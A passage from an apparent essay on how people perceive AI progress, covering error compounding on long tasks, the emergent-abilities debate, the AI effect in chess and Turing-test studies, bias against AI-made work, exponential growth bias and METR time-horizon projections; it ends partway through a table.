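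People who saw the lake graph gave the impact of climate change an average rating of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports that the two averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart ($d=0.40$, 95% interval 0.26 to 0.54). The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The result held when the researchers drew a trend line on the temperature graph, and again when 247 people saw records from five real lakes.

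A follow-up with 398 people pointed to a cause. In the lake group, 73% said the data contained a point of sudden change, compared with 56% of the temperature group, although the researchers had built every series from a steady trend. People who thought they saw a sudden change also rated the impact higher. Liu and colleagues found that a statistical model designed to detect sudden changes also falsely detected them. A slow rise in a temperature record can look like ordinary variation between years, whereas a run of "froze" followed by a run of "did not freeze" looks like a sudden change.

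The lake graph may also have had a stronger emotional effect, since the loss of a skating season is easier to picture than a one-degree rise in temperature. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the labels "froze" and "did not freeze" with temperatures above or below a fixed value. The wording had some effect when the trend was weak, but little when the trend was clear.

Nobody seems to have tested whether this result carries over to AI. If it does, people should find "it can now do my tax return" more striking than a few extra points on a benchmark. That wouldn't make their estimates more accurate. The yes-or-no form worked partly by making people see a jump that hadn't happened, so it could help someone who underestimates the total change but mislead them about its pace. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, whereas people who live through a change get one observation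 at a time. By the time the lake stops freezing, they may have forgotten how often it used to freeze.

### How steady gains turn into jumps

An AI model's yes-or-no result on a long task can change abruptly even when its underlying skill improves steadily, because small errors compound over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$. Raising its per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore raises its success rate on a 100-step task from about 37% to about 90%.

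| Success per step | Success on 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Each row has a tenth of the errors of the row above. Someone who tests models only on the 100-step task would see no change while per-step reliability rose from 50% to 90%, then a rapid shift from near-certain failure to routine success, and then almost no change again. Someone who tests single steps would see the score rise from 99% to 99.9% and conclude that progress had almost stopped. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests understate the value of better models.

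The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested what happens in practice with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model's accuracy in this test fell below 50% within 15 turns. One reason was that models made more errors when their earlier answers contained mistakes, which the researchers confirmed by planting some. Reasoning models didn't have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, against 432 for the next best model.

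Results on longer and more varied tasks depart from the formula in another way. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time. An agent's time horizon at 80% success should then be about a third of its time horizon at 50%. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had found 80% horizons that were only a quarter to a sixth as long as the 50% horizons. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that such data can't establish this, because the same pattern would appear if some tasks were harder than others.

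The real curves are less steep than the table implies, but the jump is still large. With the curve shapes that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites for leading models, an agent that became able to handle tasks ten times as long would raise its success rate on the original task from 37% to between 78% and 88%.

The jumps largely disappear on ordinary office work, though. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks, most of which take a person one to ten hours. Workers with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The success rate fell by only about 7 percentage points when a task would take a person ten times as long. In the table, the same increase in length would cut the success rate of a model with 99.9% reliability from 90% to 37%.

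A likely reason for the difference is that one wrong line is more likely to break a program than one weak paragraph is to ruin a report. The sample may also favour AI, because Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would reduce the time needed by at least 10%.

AI progress on everyday work tasks has been described as a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to 70%. For one worker, that means three failures in every ten attempts instead of four. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the worker would have to score about 350 tasks in each period. A rise from 37% to 90% would take only about a dozen per period to detect. So people can miss broad improvement in everyday work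 even if their baseline for comparison hasn't shifted, because the change is small compared with the chance variation between attempts.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have also argued about whether sudden jumps in ability are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Adding three-digit numbers is a standard example. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

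Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had produced the jumps. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. If each token is right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only when all $L$ tokens are right, the score is roughly $p^L$, the same formula as for long tasks. A smooth rise in $p$ can then look like a sudden gain. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement with model size looked gradual. They also ran more test questions and found that small models, which had seemed to fail completely, were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct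 answer.

Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can hide important errors. If the right answer to a sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A user who needs the correct total gets no benefit from a model that is nearly right, so for that user the ability does arrive suddenly, even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring.

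Later experiments suggest that scoring doesn't explain every abrupt gain. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues (2024) still found abrupt gains on two exam-style benchmarks when they measured the probability a model gave the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's writing changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can't solve at all unless it has enough layers. However, Sun and Wang (2025), whom Berti and colleagues also discuss, examined thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any benchmark.

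Chance may account for part of the disagreement. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point. Near the size at which an ability usually appears, some runs learned it and others failed, with few in between. The probability of success rose smoothly with size, but any single run looked like a jump or a failure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities also appear suddenly and at random moments during training, though earlier on average in larger models.

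*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal workings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones where possible before claiming that an ability is emergent. A continuous score can show improvement while a model still fails every test, which gives people some warning. But if chance determines when a particular model acquires an ability, even a good continuous score may show only how likely the next model is to have it.

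## Why achieved tasks stop counting as intelligence

People can notice that a machine has gained an ability and still decide that the ability has little to do with intelligence. AI researchers have complained about this for more than fifty years. In 1970 the computer scientist Bertram Raphael described AI as a collective name for problems that people don't yet know how to solve properly by computer. By that definition, a problem stops counting as AI once someone solves it.

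The best-known statement of the AI effect dates from about the same time and comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who later worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed it in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "Tesler's Theorem": AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler says in his CV that he was misquoted and actually said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and so conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

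The two versions describe different processes. In the version Hofstadter printed, a technique loses the label "AI". Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems of AI research, but people came to treat them as ordinary engineering after software could do them reliably. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck called this an odd paradox, because other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Researchers sometimes avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for commercial or political reasons when it had a poor reputation. Companies now advertise all kinds of software as AI, so the process has partly reversed.

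In Tesler's own version, people change what they mean by intelligence so that the achievement no longer qualifies. Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at MIT, observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation. Symbolic integration, a task from calculus, is an early example of an achievement that stopped counting. Hofstadter wrote, in a passage reproduced on Quotewise, that if intelligence were the ability to integrate functions symbolically, AI would already exist, because programs outdid the best people in most cases. People generally decided instead that integration had been a poor sign of intelligence, at least in a machine.

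This second process matters more for recognising progress, because if people strike each achievement off the list of things that require intelligence, the list always consists of things machines can't do, and AI always seems to be just beginning. Critics call it *moving the goalposts* when a machine passes a stated test and someone then replaces the test with a harder one. But replacing a test can be right if it turns out to have been a bad one.

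### Chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, foresaw the dispute in a 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess. He noted that people generally believed skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow their idea of thinking.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. That same year, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

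Chess looked like a good test of intelligence because a strong program seemed to need something like a human player's judgement about which moves deserve attention. Shannon estimated that there were about $10^{120}$ possible games, too many to check one by one. A machine that checked a million lines of play per second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. Hofstadter went further, guessing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

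IBM's Deep Blue met the test in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It did so mostly by searching. From the current position it generated the possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then gave each final position a score $E$ for features such as material and the safety of the king, and worked backwards:

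$$V(s)=\begin{cases}E(s) & \text{at the end of the search}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the computer is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_a$ is the position that follows from $s$ after move $a$. The computer picks the move that gives the best result if its opponent always makes the best reply. Special chips let Deep Blue examine up to about 200 million positions a second. Its designers also made it follow promising lines further than others, and grandmasters helped them prepare its openings. Shannon had described the basic procedure in 1950 but thought that a program relying on it alone would be slow and weak, which faster hardware later disproved.

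Once people knew the method, many stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter asked, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought its victory revealed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1997 that chess programmers had pursued winning at the expense of understanding. He compared them to geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing.

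Within weeks of the match, the *New York Times* presented the board game Go as a new and harder test, because it offers far more moves and its positions are difficult to score. One scientist told the paper that a computer might need a hundred years to beat the best humans at it. Nineteen years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players.

People went back on an earlier standard, but they also learned something about chess. Simon and his colleagues had tied chess to the core of the intellect, and it lost that status after a machine mastered it. But Hofstadter's 1979 guess was also a testable prediction, and it proved wrong, since Deep Blue could only play chess. In 1996, after an earlier version of Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He openly changed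 his mind, which is different from claiming that chess had never counted.

The same objection is weaker for Go. AlphaGo still relied on search, but it learned how to judge positions by studying examples and playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used a version of the same method, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. This showed that each game didn't need its own machine, though a critic could still say that board games are a small part of life.

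### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, who both try to seem human. If the interrogator can't reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. Turing argued that to pass, a machine would have to imitate people in almost any field that can be discussed in writing. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

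Several programs were said to have passed the Turing test before language models were. The best known, Eugene Goostman, convinced a third of the judges at a 2014 event that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, a persona that excused its clumsy English and gaps in knowledge. *Intelligence is not deception* (Pantsar, 2025) notes that such reports had relatively little effect.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the first rigorous evidence that a machine has passed the test in Turing's three-party format. Jones and Bergen released the main results in 2025 and the full study in May 2026. Earlier studies had often used an easier format, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. When interrogators could compare older language models with a human, they had identified the models more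 than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side for up to five minutes, then judged which witness was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median of eight messages each.

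Some of the models got only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news. Others were also told to act as an introverted young adult who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention, since even ELIZA would win half its games if people were only guessing.

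In a third experiment, 205 people recruited through Prolific played 396 games that lasted a full 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
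| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | – |

GPT-4.5 with a persona beat the real humans in both groups, by much more than chance would explain. The result for Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B is less certain. It passed among undergraduates only in the sense that its 45% wasn't significantly below 50%. With 108 games, the margin of error is about 9 points, so the interrogators may have been guessing or doing somewhat better than that.

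Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of what humans and AIs are like. A machine that fits their idea of a human and not their idea of an AI can beat a person who doesn't. The human witnesses also weren't told to play an introverted 19-year-old, as the machine was, and might have done better with that instruction.

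### What people made of the result

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* opens with an argument from a friend of the writer that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. The article says that the achievement barely made the news. The friend's claim is plausible, but nobody can test it, and people in 1995 would also have had time to discover the systems' mistakes.

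In October 2025, scientists, philosophers and musicians met at the Royal Society in London to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they agreed the Turing test should be retired. Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* also describes the speakers as fairly unanimous. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had overestimated human intelligence, because people are easy to fool. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations. The AI critic Gary Marcus accepted that language models arguably pass, but called them deeply flawed imitators.

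In *AI language models killed the Turing test*, Scapin (2025) reposted a *Nature* headline from that month with the comment that imitation never equalled intelligence. "Never" is too strong a description of what people had believed. Turing thought that if nobody could distinguish the machine from the human, there would be no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Before the result, The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence* still called passing the test good evidence of intelligence.

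Many experts rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it, so they were not changing their minds in response to a machine's success. Hernández-Orallo recalls in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that there already seemed to be a consensus to move beyond it in 2000, when he was arguing for different tests himself. In August 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell predicted in *Science* that the test would probably become another casualty of our shifting conceptions of intelligence (quoted in *What I Read*, 2024). She thought sounding fluent might not be conclusive proof of general intelligence.

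The study itself supports some of their doubts, because its results show that the test is a poor gauge of intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions, but with basic instructions it did no better than ELIZA, a 1960s program that can do neither. Adding the persona to GPT-4.5's instructions raised its overall score from 36% to 73% without making the model any more capable.

The interrogators weren't looking mainly for intelligence either. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. Turing had imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Interrogators most often explained their choices by the style of the writing. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Some judged ELIZA human because it was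 rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He and Jones suggest that since computers mastered logic and arithmetic, people have come to see social skill as the hardest thing for a machine to imitate. This would be an example of the AI effect within the test. Their explanation is a guess, because nobody ran the same test in 1950 to see what interrogators asked then.

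Machines also passed the Turing test in a different way from the one Turing hoped for, which was "child machines" that would grow up and learn much as people do, according to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024). Language models learn from vast amounts of text instead, but they do learn, without special tricks written for the test. They therefore rely much less clearly on a narrow method than Deep Blue did.

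### How AI news changes views of human nature

Most evidence for the AI effect consists of anecdotes about what experts said after a famous result. Two Stanford psychologists, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested a related idea in experiments. They had noticed that discussions of AlphaGo's victories drifted towards what AI still couldn't do. In 2023, they published the results of five studies with 5,111 participants.

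*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study in which researchers first sorted human traits into two groups. They asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were on each of 20 traits. Humans were rated more capable on all 20. The gap was small on ten "shared" traits, which included using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces, and large on ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, feeling love and having a personality.

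In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either an AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 traits is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

The remaining studies tested other explanations, such as that any article about something nonhuman but slightly humanlike would have the same effect, or that participants guessed what the researchers wanted and went along with it. The effect held up, and in the last study merely mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce it.

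Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the traits that machines now share, but people didn't. Those who read about AI considered logic just as essential to being human as before, and love and personality more essential. Tesler's remark describes a stronger effect, in which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. This evidence suggests that people give more weight to the traits machines lack without giving less to the ones machines share, although logic still becomes less important relative to the others.

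These experiments can't show people revising a test of intelligence. The researchers asked what makes someone human, not what makes something intelligent, and a person could consistently believe that logic shows intelligence while love is what makes us human. The researchers also didn't follow anyone over time. They compared two groups minutes after participants read an article, whereas the chess story took forty years. They collected the data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them.

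Progress since then has also made the division between the two lists less reliable. Humour and personality were on the distinctive list, yet GPT-4.5 beat real people in a Turing test partly by imitating both convincingly. Imitating a personality may not amount to having one, but people can no longer rely on the personality they see in a chat window to tell a person from a machine.

Other research suggests that machines can have the opposite effect and make people seem less human. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional skills, people attribute a humanlike mind to them, then judge real people, particularly employees, as closer to machines and so less human, and treat them worse. When a machine had abilities no human could have, people instead saw humans as more different from it. Contact with AI may therefore lead people to prize what is distinctively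 human or to lose sight of it, depending partly on how humanlike the machine seems.

### Discounting work because a machine made it

In other experiments, researchers keep the work the same and change only what people believe about who made it. If people rate the same picture lower when it is labelled as AI-made, the picture itself can't be the reason.

In a series of experiments, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found that participants valued images less when a label said that AI had made them. This happened even when people said they couldn't tell the image from human work, and even when the label described a collaboration between a human and an AI. Seeing an image labelled as AI-made next to one labelled as human-made also made the human artist seem more creative. Li and colleagues (2024) similarly found that readers gave argumentative essays and stories lower average ratings when they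 learned that the writer had used AI, especially if it had generated new content.

*When AI Does the Work* (Milanova and Wang, 2026) extends the finding from ratings to people's own work. In the study, 1,511 participants in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands evaluated slogans for public health campaigns. They all saw the same slogans, but a random half believed an AI system had written them, while the rest believed a human professional had. Participants who thought the slogans came from AI found the task less meaningful, and the attribution also affected how much effort participants were willing to put in.

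Blind tests can therefore produce very different results from labelled ones. In the Turing test, interrogators didn't know which witness was the machine and often chose it as the human. If they had known, they might have found the same messages empty or false.

People can apply such a discount and still recognise progress. They value a painting partly for the skill, effort and experience behind it, and many would pay less for a perfect forgery without denying that the forger can paint. Similarly, a person can believe that a model writes excellent slogans and still find evaluating them less meaningful. The discount becomes a mistake when someone uses it to judge ability, as when an editor concludes from an AI label that an argument is weak. The essay ratings come closest to this mistake, because readers were judging the quality of the writing.

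The discount also differs from the AI effect in timing, since it can apply to an AI's first attempt at a task as much as to its thousandth, while the AI effect begins only after the AI succeeds. In both cases, people give less credit because they know a machine did the work.

### When it is right to revise a test

People choose tests like the Turing test mainly because they think passing indicates something broader that they can't measure directly, such as general ability. The inference is often right for people, but a machine may acquire one skill without the others that usually go with it in a person. Someone can therefore consistently treat a calculus exam as evidence of a student's general ability but not of a program's.

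The reasoning can be written as Bayes' rule. If $G$ means that a system has general ability, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{not }G\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid G)}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{not }G)}$$

The last fraction measures how much a pass should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person in 1979 thinks there is a 10% chance that the best chess computer of the 1990s will have general ability. They expect a system with general ability to beat the world champion 90% of the time, and a system without it to win 1% of the time. If they learn only that the machine won, they should be 91% sure that it has general ability. If they also learn that fast search is enough to win, and so raise the 1% to 60%, they should be only 14% sure.

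This person still wants to know about general ability, so they haven't moved the goalposts. They have learned that success at chess is weaker evidence of general ability than they thought. They could only have learned this from a machine that won by a narrow method, since before 1997 even Shannon had reason to think search alone would be too weak. On this view, a series of discarded tests shows that people are finding out what intelligence involves. Competition makes it more necessary to revise the tests, because once a test brings fame, engineers look for the easiest way to pass it, as McCarthy's comparison with racing flies implies.

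The defence has two weaknesses. First, people examine a machine's method closely after it passes a test and hardly at all when it fails. If they look for a disqualifying shortcut only after a success, and any method looks like one once they understand it, no success can ever count. Second, the objection Brooks complained about, "it's just computation", would rule out every computer program in advance, because every program is computation.

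The other weakness is that people tend to dismiss achievements one at a time. In the example, a chess victory raised the person's estimate only from 10% to 14%, which is easy to ignore. But if one system passed ten independent tests, each as weak as that, the probability would reach 86%. Real tests aren't independent, because a single skill such as fluent writing can help with many of them, so the figure would be lower. Even so, the argument that worked against Deep Blue is harder to use against language models, because a single model can hold conversations, pass exams and write software.

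Whether revising a test is a correction or an evasion depends partly on who had called the old test sufficient. Turing had made such a claim and The Conversation's article had made a weaker one, while Hernández-Orallo had argued for other tests since 2000. If one group praises a test and another dismisses the result, neither has been inconsistent, although the public debate may seem to be. The tests' terms were also often vague to begin with. Dillon counts seven imitation games in Turing's paper. Before the three-party study, Jones told Communications of the ACM that it was unclear what score a chatbot would need to win. GPT-4.5 met the 30% standard from Turing's forecast even without a persona, but it needed one to meet the 50% standard.

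A good objection also predicts a failure that someone can check. The objection "Deep Blue can only play chess" correctly predicted that the system would fail at other tasks. Objections to the Turing test result vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

| Objection | Failure it predicts | What Jones and Bergen found |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes is too short | People catch the models in longer conversations | They didn't at 15 minutes; tests of an hour or more remain to be done |
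| People are easy to fool | Even a crude program passes | ELIZA won 23% of the short games and 17% of the long ones |
| The persona does the work | Models fail without it | They clearly failed with undergraduates, less clearly with Prolific users |
| Ordinary people are poor judges | People who know AI do better | Knowledge of language models made no consistent difference; nobody recruited experts |
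| Models only predict the next word | None stated | Nothing to check |

The objection about the persona is the strongest. Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may not be able to work out what that requires. The claim that people are easy to fool is only partly right, because most interrogators saw through ELIZA. The last objection, which Dillon made at the Royal Society, may be a fair description of how language models work, but it doesn't imply any limit on what they will be able to do, since it would apply equally to a model that passed every test anyone could devise.

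It also helps if the critic names a new test. Those who turned from chess to Go did this, so they could be proved wrong. The speakers whom Communications of the ACM quotes on retiring the Turing test didn't offer a replacement, but others have. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test". King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* calls for tests of how systems learn, reason and affect people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises a *Science* article that proposes no longer asking whether an AI can imitate, match or replace a human. These proposals differ in how easy it would be to tell whether a machine had met them, since "reasons well" leaves much more room for later argument than a task with a pass mark.

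A critic who proposes a new test after a machine passes the old one should also say what passing the new one would prove. Otherwise, the critic could name a harder test after every success and never concede anything. Someone who said that Go requires real intelligence, and says the same about poetry after a machine wins at Go, has a poor record of judging what requires intelligence and should be less confident about poetry.

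Even when people are right to revise what a test shows about intelligence, a machine that passes it has still gained the ability the test directly measures. Deep Blue may not have thought, but human champions could no longer count on beating a computer. Jones and Bergen warn that models able to pass for people in a short conversation could help with fraud and misinformation. Interrogators who often used chatbots were no better at spotting them. A bank that verifies customers by text chat has to deal with that ability now, whether or not the models count as intelligent.

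## How people project a rising curve

Someone who recognises an advance in AI may still misjudge what comes next. *Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity that keeps doubling will become. People with this bias expect growth to add about the same amount each year when it actually multiplies. Baseline shift, by contrast, affects how people see changes that have already happened.

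### What the experiments found

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) showed people numbers or graphs and asked them to continue the series by intuition. One series gave a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and participants estimated its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is about 22,000. Someone who added the last year's rise of 93 five more times would say 613. In some tasks, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. The error was larger for faster growth, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growth processes improved the estimates. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that giving people more data points from the same series didn't help either.

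Later researchers found the bias in household finance. Suppose someone borrows $1,000 and repays $100 a month for a year. The interest is $200, which looks like a rate of 20%, but the annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used US survey data to show that people tend to underestimate such rates. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after the researchers accounted for many other differences.

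Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, paid a representative US sample for accurate answers and estimated that about a third ignored compounding altogether. Someone who does this expects $100 invested at 10% a year to become $400 after 30 years, instead of about $1,745.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study the bias while an exponential process was under way. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020. Participants perceived the growth in infections as roughly linear. Those told to avoid this mistake perceived faster growth and supported social distancing more.

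### Whether instruction or presentation helps

Instruction helped in the COVID-19 studies but not in Wagenaar and Sagaria's, though the tasks differed. A warning that makes people raise their estimates improves accuracy only if growth is exponential.

The way growth is presented has clearer effects. If 1,000 infections grow by 26% a day, there will be about a million after 30 days. If preventive measures cut the growth to 9% a day, there will be only about 13,000. *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that most people greatly underestimated how many cases such measures prevent. People did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time, which in this example is three days without the measures and eight days with them. When participants were asked how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was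 correct.

Graphs are less reliable. Levy and Tasoff found that a simple graphical aid didn't reduce the bias. Romano and colleagues (2020) showed people COVID-19 deaths on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount. People who saw the logarithmic scale understood the past trend less well and made less accurate predictions. The best-known chart of AI progress, METR's, usually appears on a logarithmic scale. Readers can easily extend its straight line by eye without grasping how large the next increase is.

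Simple arithmetic may help people project exponential growth. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends the rule of 72: something that grows by $x$% a week doubles in roughly $72/x$ weeks. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000. He also advises people to write down their predictions, because those who failed to imagine the growth may later forget that they failed.

Nobody seems to have run these experiments about AI progress. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that society is underestimating AI because people predict in straight lines, but it doesn't test the claim.

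### METR's time-horizon series

METR hires skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve for the probability $p$ of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon, since $p$ is 50% when $t=h$. The first five values below are from METR's chart, as reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last value is METR's own.

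| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | METR tested it in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the time horizon's doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have been faster since 2024. METR (2026) revised the estimates in January using a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months, 131 days or 89 days would multiply the time horizon by about 3, 7 or 17 a year. Two people who both assume exponential growth can therefore disagree fivefold about next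 year's time horizon, depending on where they start the trend.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, based her January 2026 forecast on the long-run trend. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, and she expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the trend (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she judged her forecast much too conservative.

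### A worked projection

In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. A person who projects a straight line adds the same number of minutes each month. Four months after Opus 4.5, that gives

$$320+4\times\frac{320-60}{9}\approx 436\text{ minutes, or about 7 hours}$$

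A person who assumes constant doubling multiplies by the same factor each month instead:

$$320\times\left(\frac{320}{60}\right)^{4/9}\approx 673\text{ minutes, or about 11 hours}$$

The choice of method soon matters far more:

| Time after Opus 4.5 | Straight line | Constant doubling |
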